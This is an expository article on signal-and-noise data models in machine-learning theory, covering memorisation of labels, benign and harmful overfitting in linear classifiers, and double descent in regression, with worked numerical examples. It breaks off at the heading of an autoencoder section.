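# Signal-and-noise data models of generalisation and memorisation in neural network training

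## Memorising, generalising and why theorists invent data

A signal-and-noise data model is an invented probability distribution that produces inputs and labels for a neural network to learn from. The theorist builds each input from a *signal*, which many examples share and which predicts the label on new inputs, and from *noise*, which is unique to that example. Because the theorist chose these parts, the theorist can work out, often with a proof, which of them a network came to rely on. Researchers use these models to study how networks generalise, meaning that they predict well on inputs from outside their training data, and at the same time memorise, meaning that they store the answers to particular training examples.

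### Training a network

Most of this theory concerns classification. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and the task is to name each picture's class. The network learns from a *training set* of examples, each an input with its label. Researchers hold back other examples, and the *test error* is the share of these that the trained network gets wrong. The *generalisation gap* is the test error minus the error on the training set.

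The simplest flexible network has two layers. An input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each unit of the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the results to predict the label. Training means choosing the weights, also called parameters. A *loss* function measures how far the predictions are from the training labels, and *gradient descent* starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates that direction from a few examples at a time.

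A network is *overparameterised* when it has enough weights to fit every training label, even random ones, and it *interpolates* when it fits every training label exactly. Statisticians long regarded interpolation as a warning sign. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give the example of a classifier that must tell cars from bicycles after seeing five pictures of each. With enough measurements of each picture, a linear rule will separate the ten perfectly, but ten points are spread so thinly in a high-dimensional space that the rule may fail badly on an eleventh picture. The traditional remedy is *regularisation*, a penalty on large parameters that discourages exact fitting.

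### The random-label experiment

A large network can memorise random labels and still generalise well when trained on true ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels with every regulariser switched off, the same network also fitted the whole training set, but it classified 85.75% of the test pictures correctly. Turning on two regularisers, random cropping and a penalty on large weights, raised that only to 89.05%.

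The result held on ImageNet too, where a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels on more than a million pictures in 1,000 classes. Networks could also fit CIFAR-10 labels after the experimenters replaced the pictures with random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the random share. The networks were evidently learning the remaining signal and memorising the rest.

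Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction turns each input into a single number, sorts the numbers, and places one ReLU unit's threshold just below each of them. It then sets the second-layer weights in order, starting with the smallest number. Each new weight corrects the output for its own example without changing the output for earlier ones, because its unit is still at zero there. For CIFAR-10, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the formula gives 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

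This is a puzzle because classical learning theory guarantees a small generalisation gap when the set of functions open to the learner is not too flexible, and a set that can match random labels is far too flexible for the guarantee to apply. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that we cannot solve the puzzle by assuming that training only ever reaches a small and simple part of that set, because the same training procedure also reached functions that fit random labels. They add that this does not contradict the classical theorems, which have to hold for the worst possible source of data and so leave open that a very flexible network does well on data of some particular kind.

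Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels, and the generalisation gap of the unregularised network rose from about 14 percentage points to about 90. The network and training procedure alone cannot explain that difference, so an explanation must also include how inputs relate to labels. Theorists use data models to describe this relationship. They want to know for which data a network that fits every training label still has a test error near the best possible, which is called *benign* overfitting, and for which data its test error is far above that, which is called *harmful* overfitting.

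### What it means to memorise a label

Fitting a label and memorising it are different things. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Take a training algorithm A, a training set S and the i-th example in it, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The amount of memorisation is

mem(A, S, i) = P[A trained on S predicts yᵢ on xᵢ] − P[A trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ on xᵢ],

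where the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the random initial weights. Suppose that networks name an odd-looking bird correctly 95% of the time when its picture was in the training set and 15% of the time when it was not. The score is 0.80, and on Feldman's suggested threshold of around 0.5 the label counts as memorised. An ordinary photograph of a truck gets a score near zero, since a network that has seen plenty of other trucks will label it correctly either way.

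An example removed from the training set is in effect a test example, so the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over training sets. The figures from Zhang and colleagues therefore imply an average score of roughly 0.9 on random labels and 0.14 on the true ones.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in their survey, *Memorization in deep learning*, that many papers use "memorization" loosely, to mean only learning or fitting. The word has a separate sense in research on language models and privacy, where it refers to a string of training text, such as a telephone number, that someone can extract from the model word for word. Signal-and-noise models are about stored labels rather than verbatim recitation.

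### Two meanings of noise

"Noise" is also ambiguous, and more confusingly so, because papers on the same question use both meanings. *Input noise* is the part of an input that is peculiar to one example and, in the basic models, unrelated to the label, such as the particular pattern of leaves behind a bird. *Label noise* means wrong or random labels. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a rising "noise level" means that more labels are random. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) uses "noise memorization" to mean memorising input noise, which a network can do whether or not any label is wrong.

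The same network can both memorise and generalise. Suppose somebody has labelled a picture of a cat "ship". The picture contains the same signal for "cat" as thousands of others, so to answer "ship" here and "cat" elsewhere, the network needs something found only in this picture, which the input noise provides.

### Three sorts of atypical example

An atypical example is one that the common signal does not explain. It may be mislabelled, or it may be rare but valid, like a penguin among pictures of birds. It may also be an outlier, which Feldman and Zhang (2020) describe in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* as an image with no discernible features of its class. They found all three kinds among the examples with high memorisation scores.

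The effect of memorising an example depends on the kind of example. Storing the penguin may help the network with other penguins, while storing an outlier helps with almost nothing. Storing a wrong label on an otherwise ordinary picture can do harm, and is unnecessary because similar pictures reveal the right answer. Feldman argues that a learner with only one example of a kind cannot tell whether that example is a useful rarity or a useless one, and that storing neither reduces accuracy when the data contain many rare kinds.

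Training on more data makes it possible to tell mislabelled examples from rare ones. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks to perfect accuracy on one half of a dataset, continued training on the other half alone, and recorded when the network began to get each first-half example wrong. The networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. A natural explanation is that the second half contains many correctly labelled pictures resembling a mislabelled one, and training on them overwrites the wrong label, but it contains few pictures resembling a rare one. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels deliberately wrong, forgetting time identified the wrong labels with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures taken from the first round of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90.

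### What invented data make visible

Maini and colleagues ran the same test on synthetic data, using a simple data model. Each input is a long list of numbers and belongs to a group. Each group has a few positions in the list that no other group shares, and all its members have raised values there, 5 for a typical group and 4 for one meant to be harder. The model then adds Gaussian noise to every position. Rare groups have only a handful of examples. Researchers can tell exactly which positions in an input mark its group and which contain only noise, which they can't do for the pixels of a photograph.

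The benefit shows up in the weights. In the simplest case there are two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and an input is

x = yμ + ξ,

where the vector μ is the signal, common to all examples, and ξ is input noise drawn afresh for each one. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of

w·x = y(w·μ) + w·ξ.

The first term, w·μ, measures how much the classifier relies on the signal. For a training example i, the quantity yᵢ(w·ξᵢ) measures how much the classifier's answer comes from that example's own noise. If w·μ is large compared with the noise term on fresh inputs, the classifier generalises. If w·μ is close to zero and yᵢ(w·ξᵢ) is large for every training example, the classifier gets every training example right but can only guess on new inputs. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* tracks both quantities as an actual network trains, and derives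 conditions under which each dominates, in terms of the number of examples, the signal strength, the noise level and the dimension. Theorists often combine signal strength and noise level into the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the length of μ divided by the typical length of ξ.

### Why noise can serve as a tag

Noise can store information because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. If we rotate the axes so that one of two random vectors of length 1 lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. This is 0.71 in two dimensions but 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees.

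This also holds for many vectors at once. Bandeira and colleagues include an exercise to prove that, among n random points in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, all pairs very probably have inner products below √(7 ln n)/√(d − 1). For 50,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, the bound on all 1.25 billion pairs is about 0.087.

Each example's noise can therefore identify it. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) points out that one can store random vectors of this sort by adding them together, and the same method works for labels. Let w be the sum of all the yᵢξᵢ, with each ξᵢ of length about 1. We can then recover the label of example j from w·ξⱼ. The j-th term of the sum gives yⱼ. The other n − 1 terms have random signs and are each about 1/√d in size, so they largely cancel and leave an error of about √(n/d). With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the error is 0.1 against a label of ±1,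 so every label is easy to read. With 10,000 examples, the error is as large as the label and plain addition fails, although a better choice of w can correct for the overlaps between the noise vectors. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear model can fit any labelling as long as d is at least n.

A new input has its own noise, which is nearly at right angles to all the stored tags, so in the example with 100 labels the tags together shift the prediction on a new input by only about 0.1. Memorised labels can therefore sit in the same weights as a general rule without much affecting it. The rule also benefits because the signal points the same way in every example, so its contributions add up, while those of the tags do not. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* cites an analysis of simple linear networks in which a shared signal is quicker to learn than a collection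 of random labels, for roughly this reason.

It is less clear how well real images fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks began to fit images made of random pixels sooner than natural photographs with random labels, and suggested that random inputs lie further apart than photographs of the same class. This would fit the idea that tags work best when they do not overlap. But the noise in photographs is not spread equally over all directions. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that the form of the noise differs between classes in real datasets. It uses a data model in which the noise is stretched differently for each class, so the tags of two examples from one class can overlap a good deal.

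## Two noisy clusters and a linear classifier

The simplest data model that theorists can analyse in full is x = yμ + ξ with Gaussian noise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the d coordinates of ξ is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The inputs form two round clusters, one centred on μ and the other on −μ. The *margin* of a linear classifier w on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right.

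The best classifier uses μ as its weight vector. It errs only when noise along μ pushes an input past the midpoint between the clouds. This happens with probability Φ(−|μ|/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The learner does not know μ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples, where n is often much smaller than d.

### Why a few examples are enough

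The most obvious estimate is an average. Multiplying each input by its label turns every example into μ plus noise, so

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + ξ̄,

where ξ̄ is the average of the n noise vectors yᵢξᵢ. The signal comes through averaging unchanged. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, which leaves ξ̄ with a length of about σ√(d/n).

That can still be longer than μ. With d = 10,000, n = 100, σ = 1 and |μ| = 5, the leftover noise has length 10, and w points about 63 degrees away from μ. As an estimate of μ this is poor, but as a classifier it is good, because a new input has its own noise, nearly at right angles to ξ̄. On a new input the margin averages |μ|², with a spread (standard deviation) of σ|w|, or about σ√(|μ|² + σ²d/n). Dividing the average by the spread gives

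test error ≈ Φ(−√R), with R = n|μ|⁴ / (σ²(n|μ|² + σ²d)).

When the leftover noise is much longer than the signal, the second term in the denominator dominates and R is close to n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d). This quantity determines whether the classifier works. Because the signal's length is raised to the fourth power, doubling it in this range increases R about as much as using sixteen times as many examples.

The ratio of examples to dimensions, n/d, does not by itself determine the test error. Suppose that d rises to 1,000,000 while n stays at 100, and that |μ| rises from 5 to 15.8. Each example now has a hundred times as many dimensions, and the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 0.05 to 0.016, yet the test error falls from 1.3% to 0.7%. The interference between ξ̄ and a new input's noise is a sum of d terms with random signs, so it grows only like √d. The signal contributes |μ|², so |μ| needs to grow only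 like the fourth root of d for the signal to grow as fast as the interference.

Chatterji and Long (2020) compare this to the wisdom of crowds in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*. If 100 independent experts are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is still over 95% accurate after somebody reverses 25 of the votes. Similarly, a weight vector can be wrong in many coordinates and still classify well.

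### The example in numbers

With the values above, the margin on a new input averages 25 with a spread of about 11, so the test error is Φ(−2.24), or 1.3%. Margins on training examples are much larger because each example is included in the average, and its own term adds |xᵢ|²/n, about 100, to its margin. The other 99 examples add about 25, bringing the average training margin to about 125. With a spread of 11, it will practically never fall below zero, so the classifier fits all 100 labels.

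Suppose 5 of the 100 labels are wrong. The wrong examples contribute −μ to the sum instead of μ, so the signal part of w shrinks to 0.9μ. On a new input the margin averages 22.5 with a spread of 11, and the error against true labels rises only to 2.0%. A mislabelled example still adds 100 to the margin for its own wrong label, while the other examples subtract about 23. The margin for the wrong label is then about 77, seven spreads above zero, so the classifier gets this example wrong but nearly all others right.

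On Feldman's definition, the mislabelled example has a memorisation score of about 0.98, against about 0.02 for a correctly labelled one.

Halving the signal to |μ| = 2.5 raises the test error to 27%, although the classifier still fits every training label. Training margins are still about 106, but the margin on a new input averages 6.25 with a spread of 10.3. Someone who knew μ would err 0.6% of the time, so this overfitting is harmful. Reducing the test error to 1.3% would take about 6,400 examples.

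### What gradient descent finds

Averaging is convenient for calculation and closely related to gradient descent on a loss, which is how people train classifiers. Under the exponential loss, example i contributes exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), and each step of gradient descent adds every yᵢxᵢ to w, weighted by that example's current loss. If training starts from w = 0, all the losses are equal, so the first step points exactly along the average of the yᵢxᵢ.

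Later steps put more weight on examples with smaller margins, but Chatterji and Long proved that in high dimensions this does not let a few mislabelled examples dominate. Because the examples are nearly at right angles, adding one of them to w mostly raises its own margin and barely changes the others. An example with a large loss therefore contributes heavily to the next step, which brings its loss back down towards the others'. They show by induction over the steps that no example's loss ever exceeds another's by more than a constant factor. If only a small share of the labels are wrong, the correctly labelled examples then outweigh the mislabelled ones at every step, and w keeps growing in the direction of μ.

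The loss can always shrink a little further, so training never quite finishes, but the direction of w converges. Chatterji and Long rely on a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which shows that the limit is the direction of the *maximum-margin separator*, the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The same limit holds for the commonly used logistic loss.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* that when the training inputs have similar lengths and are close enough to orthogonal, this separator is a weighted sum of the yᵢxᵢ with nearly equal weights. It approaches the plain average as the overlaps between inputs vanish and their lengths become equal. They proved a similar result for two-layer networks with the leaky ReLU, a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative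 numbers instead of setting them to zero. On such data, these networks end up with a linear decision boundary.

When some labels are wrong, the weights are less equal. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, give exact weights for when all the noise vectors are orthogonal to each other and to μ. In the example with 5 wrong labels in 100, their formula gives each mislabelled example about 1.44 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. This evens out the margins, which under averaging were about 77 for wrong labels and 122 for correct ones. It also slightly raises the error against true labels, from 2.0% for the average to 2.5%. If all labels are correct, the separator and the average have the same test error.

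### The theorems

Chatterji and Long's main theorem covers a wider class of noise than the Gaussian, scaled so that σ is about 1, and lets an adversary choose which labels to corrupt, up to a fraction η. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the maximum-margin separator fits every label and has a test error, measured against equally noisy labels, of at most

η + exp(−c|μ|⁴/d).

Here c is a constant and C is a large constant. The theorem has four conditions: η is at most 1/C, n is at least C log(1/δ), |μ|² is at least C log(n/δ), and d is at least C times the larger of n|μ|² and n² log(n/δ). When a fraction η of the test labels is randomly wrong, no classifier can be sure of an error rate below η, so the exponential term measures the extra error from overfitting.

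The condition that d exceed n² guards against the overlaps between noise vectors all adding in the same direction. Two noise vectors overlap by about √d, so n such overlaps would total n√d, which could rival the example's own contribution of d. Random signs usually make the total far smaller, and Chatterji and Long suspect that the requirement can be weakened. The worked example has d equal to n², which is too small for their condition, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not covered by the theorem.

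Their bound also lacks the factor n that appears in the averaging calculation. In the example |μ|⁴/d is only 0.06, and a bound based on that number says almost nothing. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, recovered the factor for data without label errors. They proved that the test error is at most

exp(−C′n|μ|⁴/(n|μ|² + d)),

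with probability at least 1 − 1/n, provided that |μ| is at least a constant and d is at least a constant times the larger of n² and n|μ|√(log n). The fraction in the exponent is the R of the averaging rule with σ = 1, and equals 5 in the worked example. For Gaussian noise they also proved lower bounds of the same form, so apart from constants the formula cannot be improved.

Their proof uses the *minimum-norm solution*, here the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. The maximum-margin separator only has to give each example a margin of at least 1, and in general some margins are well above that. Cao and colleagues showed that in high enough dimension every margin is exactly 1, so the two solutions coincide. This helps because the minimum-norm solution has an explicit formula, which the separator usually lacks.

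Hashimoto and colleagues extended the sharper bound to data with wrong labels and found when overfitting stops being benign. Suppose a fixed share of labels is wrong, the noise is spread fairly evenly over directions, and d grows sufficiently faster than n². Overfitting is then benign when |μ| is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), and provably not benign otherwise. In the worked example, (d/n)^(1/4) is 3.2, which lies between the signal of 5 that gave a good classifier and the signal of 2.5 that gave a bad one. They also replaced the assumption of Gaussian-like noise tails with a weaker one, that the noise coordinates have slightly more than two finite moments, and allowed inputs to differ in length.

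When some labels are wrong, multiplying each example by its label puts the correctly labelled examples around μ and the mislabelled ones around −μ. A separator that fits both groups has to be almost at right angles to μ. As the signal grows, the mislabelled examples come to carry half of the total weight, however few they are. The classifier still works because it keeps a small component along μ, which is enough in high dimension. But Hashimoto and colleagues found that, once the signal is very strong, the excess error stops shrinking as the signal grows and depends on ηn/d instead, whereas a stronger signal always helps when all labels are correct.

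Most of these results assume a classifier without a constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds the constant and finds that the threshold stays the same when the noise is equally strong in all directions.

### Noise of unequal strength

Cao and colleagues also worked out how the threshold changes when the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, as it is in photographs. The averaging rule shows why it changes. The amount a training example adds to its own margin depends on the sum of the noise variances over all directions, while the interference on a new input depends on the sum of the squared variances. If a few directions carry much of the noise and many others carry a little each, the first sum can be huge while the second stays small.

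They considered noise whose variance in the k-th direction is k^(−α), with n fixed. When α = 0, the noise is equal in every direction and the signal must grow faster than d^(1/4). When α = 1/2, it only has to grow faster than (log d)^(1/4). For α between 1/2 and 1, a fixed signal length is enough to reach any chosen error rate however large d becomes, and the classifier can still fit every training label. The task is easiest when μ points in directions where the noise is weak.

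Uninformative dimensions therefore let the classifier fit wrong labels, but beyond some point they also obscure the signal. Chatterji and Long saw both effects in simulations with 100 examples, 10% wrong labels and 50 yes-or-no attributes that were weakly related to the label. They added irrelevant attributes to bring the total to as many as 3,000. The classifier fitted every training label in every run, and when the informative attributes were reliable enough, test error dipped and then slowly rose as irrelevant attributes were added.

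Chatterji and Long cite a 2009 proof by Jin that no method can learn from a fixed number of examples, even with correct labels, if the number of informative attributes grows no faster than √d, so the rise is not simply a weakness of this training method. Their separator succeeded in simulations just above that rate.

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* derives a similar threshold for networks, but with a different power of the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument fails in a fixed low dimension because the noise vectors are no longer nearly orthogonal.

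### Storing a label and expressing it

In the worked example, the classifier holds five wrong labels, but they hardly affect its predictions on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, turns this observation into two definitions that apply to any learner. *Storage* is the information that the trained model retains about its training labels beyond what the training inputs already reveal. *Expression* is the information about the training sample that the model's predictions on new inputs contain. Expression at an input x is the entropy of the predictions that retraining on many fresh samples would give at x. It is 0 bits if the predictions always agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two classes.

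Nikolaou proved that every interpolating learner stores the same amount of information, n times the entropy of the label given the input. Running the model on the training inputs recovers every label, so the model must contain all the randomness in the labels. The amount of information stored therefore cannot distinguish a good interpolator from a bad one.

Nikolaou built a *memorise-and-smooth* learner to show how much storage and expression can differ. Each input in the test problem has a number from 0 to 7, which determines the correct label, and 16 random bits, which do not affect it. Labels are wrong 20% of the time for even numbers and 10% for odd ones, so even the best classifier errs on 15% of cases. The learner keeps its training set in a look-up table. It returns the stored label, right or wrong, for any input in the table, and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training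 examples with the same number. There are more than half a million possible inputs and only 4,096 training examples, so new inputs are rarely in the table.

Nikolaou compared it with four standard learners that fitted the training labels equally well, each storing about 2,437 bits of label noise. Excess error is the test error above the unavoidable 15%.

| Learner | Expressed information, bits | Excess error |
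|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example, even when that label is wrong. A random forest averages many decision trees, which removes most of the errors that each tree memorised. For two classes, Nikolaou proved an exact formula that splits excess error into two sources. One is expression, meaning predictions that change with the training sample, and the other is inputs on which the learner's most frequent prediction is wrong. The second source was negligible for these learners, so their ranking by expression matches their ranking by error.

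The same measure distinguishes the two versions of the cluster example. With 5% of labels wrong, the averaging classifier stores roughly 30 bits of label noise whether |μ| is 5 or 2.5. On average over new inputs, it expresses about 0.13 bits when |μ| is 5 and 0.85 bits when |μ| is 2.5.

A neural network did less well on Nikolaou's test problem. For a network with 512 hidden units, trained until it fitted the noisy labels, increasing the number of examples from 256 to 4,096 raised the excess error from 0.051 to 0.075 and the expressed information from 0.35 to 0.47 bits. Fitting noisy labels with a large network therefore does not guarantee benign overfitting, even when a simple rule exists.

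Expression can also be measured without any correct labels, by training on two separate halves of a dataset and comparing the predictions. On five real datasets with up to 30% of training labels deliberately wrong, Nikolaou found a median rank correlation of 0.94 between expressed information and test error across 19 versions of common learners. The measure fails when label errors favour one class, because all the learners then acquire the same shifted boundary. Retraining reproduces the shift, so the learners give wrong answers despite low expression.

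## Double descent in linear regression and in a small autoencoder

The worked example in the previous section had 100 dimensions for every training example. If the number of dimensions grows from a small value while the training set stays fixed, the test error often shows *double descent*: it falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can first fit every training label, and then falls again. The same curve can appear as the training set grows or as training continues. Belkin and colleagues coined the name in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back at least three decades, to work by Opper, and shows it in both a linear model and a deep network.

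### Why the error peaks

In linear regression, theorists can calculate the whole curve. Each of n training examples has p features, which are the coordinates of its input x, and its label is a number rather than a class:

y = x·β + ε.

Here β is the vector of true weights and ε is label noise with variance s². The signal strength, r², is the squared length of β. If the features are independent with variance 1, r² equals the variance of the part of the label that the features predict.

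The learner picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training set. When p is larger than n, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly, and the learner picks the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent from zero finds this solution on its own, because each step adds multiples of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span. The *excess error* is the average squared difference between the learner's prediction on a new input and the best prediction, x·β.

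The peak comes from directions that the training inputs barely cover. Suppose the training inputs vary by about 1 along most directions but by only 0.1 along one. The fit needs a weight of 5 along that direction to absorb a label error of 0.5. New inputs vary by about 1 along it, so predictions for them will be off by about 5, ten times the label error.

With many more examples than features, every direction is well covered and label errors mostly average out. When p is close to n, random inputs almost always leave some direction poorly covered. At p = n the fit has to use that direction, because n equations in n unknowns have only one solution. The singular values of the n-by-p matrix of training inputs measure how well the inputs cover each direction. For independent features of variance 1, the smallest non-zero singular value is about |√n − √p|. With 100 examples, this is 2.9 for 50 features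 and 4.1 for 200 features. For 100 features the approximation gives zero, and the actual value is typically around 0.1. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses the smallest singular value to explain the location of the peak and the shape of the curve.

Beyond the peak, the model has more directions than it needs to fit the training data, so it can reproduce the same label errors with small weights on many features. The linear classifier stored wrong labels in the same way.

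Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold* that test error peaks only if three conditions hold together: the training inputs barely vary in some direction, new inputs do vary in that direction, and the labels contain something that the best linear rule cannot explain. Real data can easily meet these conditions. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* shows test error spiking at the interpolation threshold in ordinary linear regression on datasets of Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy.

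### The curve in numbers

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the excess error for independent features of variance 1. Let g = p/n be the number of features per example. As n and p grow with g fixed, the excess error tends to

s²g/(1 − g) when g < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) when g > 1.

Below the threshold, the only error comes from fitting label noise. Above it, the model also misses part of the signal, because the minimum-norm solution lies in the n-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. If the features are equally strong in all directions, this space contains on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of β, and the solution misses the remaining 1 − 1/g.

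The table uses r² = 1 and s² = 0.25. The last column shows *ridge regression*, which penalises the squared length of the weights, with the penalty strength set to its best value.

| Features per example, g | Missed signal | Amplified label noise | Excess error | Excess error with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
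| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Without a penalty, the error grows without limit as g approaches 1 from either side. Beyond this threshold, it falls to a minimum of 0.75 at g = 2, then climbs slowly towards 1, the error of always predicting zero. At g = 0.5 the error is only 0.25, and it is lower still with fewer features per example, so the second descent does not reach as low an error as the first. If label noise is at least as strong as the signal, the interpolating solution is always worse than predicting zero.

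The length of the weights follows a similar curve. By the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, their squared length is 3.4 at g = 1.1 and 0.13 at g = 10. Adding features therefore keeps the weights short, a little like a ridge penalty. An actual ridge penalty does this better and removes the peak.

More data can also increase the error. With 200 features and 100 examples, g is 2 and the excess error is 0.75. With the same 200 features and 180 examples, g is close to 1 and the excess error rises to 2.35. With 400 examples, the error falls to 0.25.

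### When more features give the lowest error

In the table, the features together always carry the same amount of signal, so adding features brings no new information. The second descent can reach a lower test error than the first only if new features add information.

One way is for the learner to start with only some of the relevant features. The missing features' contribution to the label acts as extra label noise, which shrinks with every feature added. Hastie and colleagues considered independent features with a missing share of signal equal to (1 + g)^(−a). With a = 1 and the same r² and s² as in the table, the excess error never drops below 1 before the threshold. Its lowest value is 0.94, at about six features per example, which is only slightly better than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

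The advantage is clearer when many features are noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities. In a second model, the label depends on d hidden variables, and each feature is a weighted sum of these plus its own noise. Adding features averages out this noise. For natural choices of the parameters, the error keeps falling beyond the threshold however many features the learner adds. At large g the best ridge penalty goes to zero, so exact fitting is the best choice.

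Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, found a similar result for a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the second is trained. If the signal is strong enough compared with the label noise, the networks with the lowest test error have far more weights than examples and almost no training error.

### Where label noise can hide

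Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which inputs make exact fitting benign. Their condition depends on the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Set aside the k strongest directions and define two measures of how many directions remain:

aₖ = (Σ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and bₖ = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²),

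with all sums over i > k. If the remaining variances are equal, both measures simply count the directions. If they are unequal, both are smaller than the count.

Let k* be the smallest k for which aₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Up to constant factors, label noise then adds

s²(k*/n + n/bₖ*)

to the error, with k and b taken at k*. The learner in effect estimates k* strong directions in the ordinary way, which costs k*/n, and hides the label noise in the many weak directions, which costs n divided by their effective number. If k* is not small compared with n, the overfitting is harmful. To keep the signal as well, it is enough that a₀, the total variance divided by the largest single variance, is small compared with n.

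Suppose there are 1,000 examples, five directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Then k* is 5, and the two noise terms are 0.005 and 0.01. The total variance is only 15, so the model also retains the signal. Independent features of equal variance meet only half of the condition. If p is much larger than n, the model can fit label noise with little harm to its predictions, but a₀ equals p, so it loses the signal, as in the last row of the table.

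The cluster example of the previous section, with 10,000 dimensions and |μ| = 5, has the same problem. Its a₀ is about 386, which is too large for 100 examples, and minimum-norm regression predicts only about 0.2 on average where the label is 1. It still works as a classifier because classification uses only the sign of the prediction.

Benign cases are rare if the inputs have infinitely many directions and their distribution stays fixed as n grows, because the variances must fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. Among variances of the form k^(−α) times (log(k + 1))^(−β), only α = 1 with β above 1 is benign. A large but finite dimension allows many more patterns, including a few strong directions plus a little noise spread evenly over the rest. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that this may matter for deep networks too, but their theorem does not cover them because it assumes that inputs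 are linear mixtures of independent components. That assumption fails even for the very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their weights.

The condition also depends on the learner preferring weights with a small Euclidean length. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that with other measures of length, such as the sum of absolute weights, the result can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

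### Is the second descent an artefact?

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that, in regression on random Fourier features (fixed random waves computed from the input), adding features has a different effect on each side of the peak. Until there are n features, each new one adds a dimension to the fit. After that, the fit always uses n dimensions, and extra features only improve the choice of dimensions. When the two effects are plotted separately, the first gives the traditional U-shaped curve and the second gives a steadily falling one, so double descent results from joining the two curves end to end.

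*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) disputes part of this. It measures complexity by the similarity of a model's features. By that measure, complexity keeps rising with the number of random Fourier features, and a second descent still occurs. The paper also counts random forests and linear regression as genuine cases of double descent. But it agrees with the critics about some well-known neural network results on handwritten digits. In those results, the second descent begins exactly where the experimenters changed how they set the initial weights, and the larger networks were less complex.

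The dispute is about how to label the horizontal axis. Neither side denies that error peaks when p is near n, or that label noise is amplified there.

### An autoencoder that stores examples, then features

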